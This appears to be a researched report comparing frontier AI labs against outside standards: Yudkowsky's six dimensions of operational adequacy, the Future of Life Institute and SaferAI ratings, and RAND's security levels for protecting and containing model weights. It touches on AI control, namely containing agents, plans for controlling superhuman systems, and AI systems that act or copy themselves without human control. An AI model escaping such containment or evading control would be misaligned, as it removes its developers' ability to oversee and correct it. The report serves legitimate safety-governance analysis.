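# How Frontier AI Labs Measured Up to Outside Standards of Operational Adequacy, 2023 to 2026

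## What an operationally adequate AI developer would look like

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The largest labs hope to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and several of their leaders have said that it could go catastrophically wrong. Outsiders can learn a lot about a lab's models by using them, but they have much more trouble learning what would matter if a model became very dangerous: whether a thief could copy it, who could overrule the people in charge, whether an engineer who found a problem could stop a release, and whether the company would give up a commercial advantage to fix the problem. Between 2023 and 2026, a number of nonprofits, academics, journalists and former employees tried to answer these questions.

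Eight companies come up most often in their work:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes Claude.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini.
- Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own models.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. It is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*.
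- DeepSeek is a Chinese developer with a stated interest in very advanced AI.
- Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese retail group Alibaba, makes the Qwen models.
- Z.ai, also Chinese, appears under its older name, Zhipu AI, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard from a US nonprofit.

The three Chinese companies release open models, which anyone can download and modify, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep theirs closed, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

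### The six dimensions

In 2017 an AI researcher asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work that people can) would need. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. His answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, dates from November of that year, before Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek were founded. A month later MIRI (2017) published much the same list of qualities, called a project that had them "strategically adequate" (the post now reads "operationally adequate"), and added that no existing project met all the conditions. *Six Dimensions* was not published until 30 May 2022. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the staff had repeatedly failed to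 produce a rewrite they liked, so they released the draft almost unchanged.

For each dimension, Yudkowsky described a "token", an "improving" and an "adequate" level. He was a little reluctant to do this because he tends to sort things into adequate and not adequate, and "improving" is still not adequate.

Trustworthy command concerns who has legal and practical control of the project's code and of any running AI. A project reaches the token level if the people in control do not oppose the very idea of alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. At the adequate level, everyone in the chain of command, including every board member, is fully aware of how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board would not object if the technical leaders kept disk-erasure measures ready in case the board suddenly decided to give the AI away. In a comment under *Two clarifications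 about "Strategic Background"*, Bensinger described this level as one where non-technical leaders cannot interfere, and will not object, if the technical leaders need to delete a code base or abort the project.

Closure is a project's ability to keep its discoveries from getting out. At the token level, a researcher can choose not to publish, at some personal cost. At the improving level, a group within the project keeps its work private with the leadership's approval. At the adequate level, everyone on the project must understand and agree with the secrecy, and information must go only to those who need it.

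Opsec, short for operational security, is about theft. The token bar is that random people cannot wander through the building, and the improving one that "your little brother cannot steal the IP". The adequate bar is a long way above both. No major government can steal the project's work silently without a nonroutine effort, and every project member passes something like the screening for a government security clearance. The code runs in a server room with no connection to outside networks, with cleared guards in the room, and not on a commercial cloud. (He stopped short of demanding that theft by a state be impossible.)

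The token level of common good commitment requires only that leaders not openly say dictatorship is great as long as they are the dictator. Adequate leaders have explicitly committed themselves to something like "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. In the short run, they would put not destroying humanity ahead of acting on every idea that seems good to them.

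Yudkowsky considered alignment mindset the hardest dimension. An adequate project has a technical lead who has already originated new, deep alignment measures and who holds "effectively unlimited political capital within the organization". It builds the least capable AGI that will do the job, since each added capability is another thing to align. It also writes down its alignment assumptions and monitors whether they stay true. Yudkowsky gave no test that a stranger could use to identify a suitable lead. He thought people with only ordinary caution cannot recognise the next level up, and at the time he saw no way to reach it except by trusting himself or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares.

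Resources means money, researchers and computing power, and he wanted a project to have enough of them to gain time. His summary describes a lead of a year or more over less cautious competitors. In his stricter graded version, a one-year lead counts only as "improving". An "adequate" project needs a two-year lead over everyone else, with no obvious way for rivals to catch up even if they tried.

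Three of the dimensions also have an "excellent" level. He warned that trying to reach it in command and opsec would probably do harm, because the obvious way to try is through governments and armies whose own command he did not trust.

### Why the bars are so high

Most of this follows from Yudkowsky's expectation that a project would unavoidably spend at least a year with an AGI that it could run dangerously but not yet safely. By "safely" he meant only getting the system to perform one limited task that would stop anyone else from destroying the world shortly afterwards. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, trade transparency for capability, run the system at full power and cause a catastrophe.

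In his view, a leak in that period would be fatal. If the code reached the wider world, destruction would follow automatically. If it reached several intelligence agencies or commercial spies, destruction would be extremely likely, since at least one of them would get the alignment question wrong and each would fear the others. Leaked ideas would be dangerous even without the code. He guessed that someone who had the key insights could build an unalignable version with a tenth of the labour, and sooner. Closure is therefore a separate requirement from opsec, because guards and encryption can't stop a researcher from explaining the crucial trick at a conference.

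Haste would be fatal because the project itself could cause a catastrophe by running its system before it is safe. If a rival is two months behind, a lab that needs a year of safety work has to choose between running its system too early and letting somebody else do so. MIRI therefore asked for a lead large enough to give the project substantial time for safety measures.

The developer needs good values for a different reason. Yudkowsky expected the first usable AGI to be weak by later standards and unable to defend anyone against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to watch every other AGI project closely and be able to stop it. They alone could then veto anything people later did with the technology, and a narrow-minded group could permanently close off most of what the future might hold.

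He also observed that when two projects merge, the merged project has the lower of their two levels. If a lab that screens its staff merges with one that only has them sign non-disclosure agreements, the merged lab has unscreened staff.

### What the labs publish

None of the companies has adopted the 2017 list as its standard. Several have a safety framework, a published policy listing the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the twelve is Chinese.

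The usual framework relies on capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

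The safeguards limit what users can get the model to do and protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Eleven of the twelve policies covered weight security. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. xAI's policy set a condition for halting a release but none for halting development.

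Companies commonly publish a system card (also called a model card) with a new model, reporting the tests they ran and the safeguards they applied. Outside raters rely heavily on these documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) states as a limitation that its staff cannot independently verify companies' claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful.

### From six dimensions to four tests

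Many of the 2017 bars describe what people inside a company understand and intend. Outsiders can't check whether a board is "fully aware" of a danger, but they can sometimes check for the arrangements they would expect a fully aware board to make. They have concentrated on four of these arrangements.

Security carries over most directly from Yudkowsky's criteria. It covers opsec and the part of closure that concerns theft. Yudkowsky wrote mostly about code, but the main target is now model weights. The test is still what sort of attacker the lab could withstand. Security also includes containment, since a server room without outside connections keeps the model in as well as keeping thieves out. The question of theft does not apply to open models, because the company has already given the weights away.

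The independence of control criterion is derived from two of the original criteria, trustworthy command and common good commitment. An outsider can ask who appoints and removes the directors, what duties they owe, and whether investors or a founder can bypass them. For instance, the Future of Life Institute looks for enforceable commitments in a company's legal structure that put safety ahead of profit. This criterion is weaker than the original in one important way, because a fully independent board can still dismiss the danger. In the 2017 text, Yudkowsky shrewdly counted practical influence as well as votes, and worried about even a single director who could sway a majority of the board.

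Outsiders judge the authority of safety staff by who signs off on a release and whether the chief executive can overrule them. This proxy is far from Yudkowsky's standard, which calls for someone who leads the technical work and shapes the system from the start. The safety committees that outsiders now examine mostly review models that other people have built, and even a real veto over release comes after most of the design choices.

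The last test is willingness to pause, which is not one of the six dimensions but follows from them. A two-year lead helps only if the lab at some point stops making its models more capable and uses the time for safety work. For that, somebody must have the power to halt the project, which is how Bensinger explained trustworthy command. Observers therefore check whether the company has made a pause commitment, a written promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready, and whether it keeps that promise when the occasion arises. They also look for a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards or its pause depending on what rivals do. Such clauses are unsurprising on the 2017 reasoning, because a lab without a lead has no spare time and would find a promise to stop unilaterally hard to keep.

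### A pessimistic standard, and milder ones

All of this rests on a very dark view of alignment. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that the task he considered too difficult was getting any significant chance that anyone survives at all. Many people who work on the problem reject that view. Bensinger conceded as much in the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2022 posting: nearly everyone working on alignment full-time, he wrote, made more optimistic assumptions than MIRI did, for example that the first decisive AI systems would be safe by default. (He thought those assumptions unrealistic.)

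The disagreement changes what one should ask of a lab. If safe operation becomes possible soon after dangerous operation does, the year of exposure shrinks and a careful project needs less of a lead. If well-aligned systems can defend against badly aligned ones, a leak would do serious harm but the world could recover, and labs would have to weigh the case for strict secrecy against the benefits of letting outsiders inspect the work. The four tests depend less on this disagreement than the six bars do. Even someone who worries little about alignment has reason to care whether criminals can steal a model that helps with weapons, and whether anyone at the company can delay its release.

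Outside bodies have used milder benchmarks. METR describes the aim of safety frameworks as keeping risks at an acceptable level, which leaves companies considerable room to decide what is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade each company from A to F in six domains and averages the results, so openness about a model's intended behaviour can make up for a poor plan for controlling it. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a lab that fails on one dimension is not adequate, however well it does on the others. The institute also gives no grade for protecting model weights, because companies disclose too little about it. A good grade from such a body would therefore not show that a lab met the 2017 standard, but a bad one would mean the lab had failed a standard that people can accept without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism.

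## How the external ratings work and why they disagree

Most press coverage of these milder benchmarks is about the ratings from the Future of Life Institute and from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that scores the wording of safety frameworks. In 2025 both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and neither rated any company highly. They disagreed on the order of lower-ranked companies, including Google and Meta, mostly because they measure different things. Some of the gaps between companies' scores are also too small to mean much.

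### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The institute's staff chose nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of its index, using a public leaderboard of model quality, signs of continued investment, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia each get at least one entry. Mistral, a French developer of open models, appeared for the first time.

The staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

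- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests a company ran on its current flagship model, and whether outsiders could test the model before release.
- Current Harms (nine) covers results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking and, since 2026, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (four) covers the published policy, using indicators that SaferAI developed.
- Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
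- Governance and Accountability (four) has one indicator on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (ten) runs from publishing the standing instructions a company gives its model to its lobbying on safety laws.

The evidence came from company documents, news reports, other organisations' assessments and a 35-question survey that the institute emailed on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, which counted against them because answering the survey is one of the Information Sharing indicators. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect anything later.

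Seven reviewers graded the companies, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their own field, giving every company one letter grade per domain and deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

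These are the Summer 2026 results:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
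| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The series began in late 2024. The first edition gave Anthropic a C, Meta an F, and the other four companies D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The numerical scores for the next two editions are in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the Winter edition.

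| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
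| DeepSeek | not included | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not included | not included | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | not included | not included | not included | F (0.33) |

### What the letters hide

Each letter stands for a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's six domain letters in Summer 2026 are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The two numbers differ because the overall score averages the domain scores with their decimals, while the letters evidently round down. Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ (2.3), even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). A domain score of 2.95 would appear in the table as a B-, and the extra quarter of a point would show up only in the overall score.

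The same rounding explains OpenAI's apparent decline. Its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+, so the institute lowered its grade to a C and marked it with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C and got no arrow. Z.ai ranks one place above Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a point, even though Alibaba Cloud's domain grades are slightly better.

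One reviewer lowering one grade could account for OpenAI's entire 0.03 fall. Suppose five reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company from a B to a C. The domain average falls by 0.2, and the overall score, which averages six domains, falls by 0.2/6, or about 0.03.

This matters most in the lower half of the ranking. In Winter 2025 only 0.19 points separated fourth place (xAI, 1.17) from eighth (Alibaba Cloud, 0.98), so the order of those five companies meant very little. xAI's later drop to 0.65, about half a grade point, is far more than one reviewer's change of mind in one domain could cause. DeepSeek's score is harder to interpret. It more than doubled within 2025 and then more than halved by the following summer. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell how far the reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek in any edition.

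The Summer 2026 report is inconsistent about some of these grades. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the table but a C+ in the text, which is the grade it would get if scores were rounded to the nearest letter grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the C. The text also gives the highest grade in Existential Safety as a C-, although no company got more than a D+, and the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index gives a coarser scale without pluses and minuses. None of these slips changes the ranking, but they are a good reason to quote the number along with the letter.

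### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's method is narrower and much more explicit. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses only the frameworks that twelve companies published after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. System cards, research papers and news reports earn no credit.

The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for and whether it has worked out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that it had reached that point. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. One criterion, for example, is whether the framework states a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of danger. A company could meet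 it with a number, such as deaths for biological risks or economic damage for cyberattacks, or with a scenario described in words.

SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A framework that barely acknowledges a criterion gets 10, and one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps gets 50. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance, and then two more checked all the results for consistency. Within each group, SaferAI weights the criteria by how important it thinks they are. It has published the weights, along with more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions.

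Here are the scores of the five best-known labs, from a revision of the paper made after February 2026. The median and the "peer ceiling" cover all twelve companies.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
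| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The lowest score, 8%, went to Cohere, a Canadian developer. An earlier version of the paper had Anthropic at 35% and the ceiling at 52%. Anthropic's score is for its policy of May 2025 and takes no account of the rewrite it published in February 2026. (SaferAI also keeps ratings on its website, which it updated in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.)

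SaferAI's peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the highest-scoring company's provisions on each criterion. In governance the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so good provisions exist but most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis and evaluation the ceiling is only 39%, so companies have few good provisions to copy from one another.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework it was marking, which is awkward even though the paper discloses it in a footnote.

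SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a high score would not show that a company's precautions work. A framework would still earn marks for a capability threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model. Readers of press coverage could easily miss this. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), for instance, told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in exemplary fashion. SaferAI's own scale does use the word "implementation", but the scorers saw only the framework document.

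### The smaller ratings

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives seven companies percentage scores in its own categories (Stein-Perlman, 2025). One category is whether a company plans for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and for safety turning out to be hard. In mid-2025, Google DeepMind scored 26% in this category, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. FLI's panel, grading Existential Safety at about the same time, also rated OpenAI lowest of the three (F), but put Anthropic (D) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (D-). Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025.

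Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what developers disclose. Its first edition came out in October 2023, and another followed in May 2024. Fortune (2023) quoted Rishi Bommasani, one of its creators, who complained that many top labs no longer released their models and sometimes published no paper even about a widely used one. The index can show that trend well, but it was never meant to show which model is safer.

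METR's comparison of twelve frameworks gives no scores, but it shows disagreements about risk that a ranking would hide. METR notes that the frameworks of Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA emphasise the risks of particular applications rather than focusing solely on catastrophes. Cohere explains that it leaves out AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control because it considers the research on them immature. SaferAI's criteria give Cohere a low score for this disagreement, and it came last with 8%. Readers may think Cohere is wrong about the risk, but they could not learn its reasons from the score alone.

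In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI instead measured how much an attacker would have to spend to break the safeguards of four leading models.

### Meta against Google DeepMind, July 2025

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published new ratings on the same day in July 2025, and TIME reported them together. SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, at 22% to 20%, but the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D.

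Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, told TIME that Google had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. A Google DeepMind spokesperson objected that the two reports left out some of the company's safety work. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's framework has concrete scenarios for how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and fuller commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

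The two July reports conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. The institute gave Google DeepMind and Meta the same grade, a D+, in its Safety Frameworks domain, which covers the same sort of document that SaferAI reads. Google DeepMind's lead came from the other five domains, especially Information Sharing, where it got a B and Meta got a D. Judging by the letter grades, that domain accounts for almost half of the gap in their overall scores. So neither organisation rated Google DeepMind's framework much better or worse than Meta's, and SaferAI's two-point margin is too small to support a claim that Meta managed its risks better.

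SaferAI based its first ratings, which Chow (2024) covered in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, on everything the companies had published. For the second round, it considered only their frameworks and added criteria. Google DeepMind's score fell, and OpenAI overtook it. According to TIME, SaferAI said the more detailed method explained some of the differences, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole fall to Google DeepMind getting worse. It would also be wrong to attribute all of the gains at Meta (from 14% to 22%) and xAI (from 0% to 18%) to those companies getting better.

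The case for reading only frameworks is fairly strong. A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a system card or research paper records what the company did once. In a 2022 paper, for example, Anthropic described open-ended attempts to find new dangers in its models, and Stelling and colleagues say that nobody can tell from this whether it still does so. Large companies also publish more, so counting every document would reward them for volume. Frameworks now have some legal force too, since a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

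But SaferAI doesn't score whether companies keep their promises, though its paper mentions that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share its test results. SaferAI's method also can't give a low score to a company without a framework, so Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai are missing from its table. The institute's panel does grade those four, and it can take account of news reports about what a company did. The panel's broader evidence is more useful for judging whether a lab is operationally adequate, while SaferAI's scores are better for finding exactly which commitment is missing.

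### Other choices that move the scores

Disclosure weighs heavily in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best letter grade in Information Sharing and their worst in Existential Safety. Disclosure also affects grades in the other domains, because reviewers depend on what companies reveal, and the institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice. One reasonable argument for rewarding openness anyway is that outsiders can find mistakes in a plan only if they can read it. But more openness may not always be safer. Stein-Perlman's criteria call on companies to share information about risks and incidents but to hold back some research that would make models more capable, and Yudkowsky's requirement of closure would have them hold back much more.

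Raters also have to decide whether present-day harms belong in the same grade as catastrophic risk. SaferAI leaves them out. In the index they make up a sixth of the score, but they account for a larger share of some companies' points. Calculated from its letter grades, half of Z.ai's points come from Current Harms, a domain that relies heavily on benchmark results. A company whose model refuses dangerous requests on a benchmark may still have no plan for a model it can't control. But a rating that ignores harm that has already happened loses some of the best evidence of how a company behaves under commercial pressure. It is probably best to read the domain grades separately.

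Both organisations say that they grade against absolute standards rather than on a curve. The institute gives its reviewers a grading scale that stays the same whatever a company's size or country. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and says that they are aspirational. A company that scores 34% has therefore fallen short of a standard that no company could be expected to meet. SaferAI's peer ceiling shows how much of that shortfall the company could fix by copying its rivals. The index has no equivalent, so a reader who sees a D+ for Existential Safety can't tell whether the company has neglected something feasible or whether nobody yet knows how to do better.

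The last choice is between expert discretion and fixed weights. A reviewer for the index who thinks that one reckless decision outweighs three good policies can grade accordingly. This is an advantage because safety failures don't average out. The drawback is that outsiders can't trace how the evidence led to the grade. SaferAI's published weights and reasons let a critic dispute a single score and recalculate the total. This method still requires judgement, because someone chose the weights, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Their team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, which makes the scores more consistent but leaves the paper with no measure of how much independent scorers would differ.

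The agreement at the top should also not be given too much weight. The Future of Life Institute noted in its newsletter that SaferAI's 2025 ratings resembled its own, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. For the institute's Summer 2026 ratings, SaferAI supplied evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, and the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for Existential Safety. The institute's panel still did its own grading, but it might well have missed anything SaferAI overlooked in a framework.

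### Objections to the index and its publisher

Mistral came last in the Summer 2026 index. When asked for comment, it said the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to an AFP story published by NDTV. (The story swaps the ranks of two Chinese companies; Z.ai was fifth and DeepSeek eighth.) Mistral's objection is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and the developer of an open model has given up most of its power to do so.

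Open-model developers can still meet most of the indicators. They can publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and answer a survey. Z.ai, which also releases open models, did answer. Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework, but SaferAI lists it among six companies that hadn't. If anything, testing before release matters more for an open model, since the developer cannot recall it afterwards. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also fared worst in a tracker of how models behave when they act on their own, and that result doesn't depend on any company's paperwork.

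A better reason for caution is that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. Its stated goal is to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, and its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, uses the results to make that case in the press. Commenting on the Winter 2025 grades in Fortune (2025), he argued that companies were chasing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. The Summer 2026 report ends by calling for strict enforcement of new AI laws and for commitments to pause that do not depend on what competitors do. Some reviewers are also campaigners, including Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation.

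The institute's views also affect what it measures. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another covers the company's lobbying on safety laws. Refusing to endorse a ban is a policy position, and a company that refuses could still protect its models very carefully.

The possible distortion is limited, however. If a reviewer gave all ten Information Sharing indicators equal weight, each would make up one sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points. The endorsement and the survey question together could move a company's score by about 0.14 points. That would have been enough to change the order in the middle of the Winter 2025 table, but not to close the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI. The institute also publishes the evidence it gives the reviewers, and says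 it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Supporters think this kind of public pressure is useful in itself. When the first edition came out, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told TIME that such ratings help hold firms to their safety commitments.

A more ordinary misuse is to treat the scores as certifying how safely a given model performs. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers against this and recommended using the scores to compare how vendors govern themselves.

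## Security: protecting the models and containing them

SaferAI scores the wording of labs' security promises, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade how well labs protect model weights, so their ratings don't show how hard it would be to steal from a lab. The evidence for that comes from what each lab says it defends against, a few thefts and leaks, and some unusually detailed accounts of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026.

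A lab has to stop outsiders and disloyal staff from copying its model weights. It also has to keep its AI agents within the limits it sets. Agents are models that work through a task by themselves, running programs and using other tools.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of protecting models uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research nonprofit RAND. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the expense of building a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the computing cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

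Each security level (SL) describes the attackers a lab could probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who make only a moderate effort or aren't after this lab in particular. The lab brings in outside security reviewers and keeps every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, behind two independent layers of security.
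- SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, meaning the kind a top cyber power can run more than a hundred times a year. The lab builds its critical protections into hardware, has four independent layers and vets its investors.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Except when the model is serving customers, its weights stay on a completely isolated network, and there are eight layers.

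A lab can't make up for weak security in one place by strengthening it in another. If it guards the weights in a data centre but a researcher has a second copy on a laptop, a thief will try to steal that copy instead.

RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn SL5 into a working standard, appeared in 2026. RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the top two, so the upper levels are educated guesses about what would work. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

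Yudkowsky's "adequate" bar for opsec falls between RAND's SL4 and SL5. Its limit on silent theft by governments is close to the definition of SL4, but its requirements for cleared staff and an isolated server room look more like SL5.

### What the labs say they can withstand

Anthropic has been the clearest about which attackers it is not defending against. Its security standard for more dangerous models, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), took effect with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing before it had a model that needed the standard. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that one measure limits outbound traffic. This makes theft harder because a frontier model's weights are very large files that a thief would have to move out.

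On 14 May, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they work for a state, so ASL-3 no longer requires protection against a skilled employee, though it may still stop an ordinary disgruntled one. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it was substantial by RAND's scale, which describes reducing the risk from insiders as a key goal of SL3.

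Anthropic's announcement also put most state attackers out of scope. The standard covered only those using already familiar methods, according to a footnote that the website AI for Less Suffering reproduces. By its own account, then, Anthropic was not aiming for SL4 or the 2017 bar with this standard, and it deserves some credit for saying so.

Google DeepMind ties its policy to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. The SL2 recommendation is surprisingly low, since RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders at all and that insiders are among the biggest risks to a lab at that level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company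 applies some security measures before a model reaches a threshold, and that it has extended its safety reviews to its own large-scale use of systems that could accelerate AI research.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists security practices for a model at its "High" level but doesn't place them on RAND's scale. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company could keep that promise with quite weak security if anything stronger would cost too much.

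These are all statements of intent, and outsiders have little to check them against. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, could give only a personal estimate of the labs' security levels because the labs don't state them publicly.

### Known thefts and leaks

RAND counted one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both companies also release models openly, so these leaks show little about how well a lab protects weights it means to keep secret.

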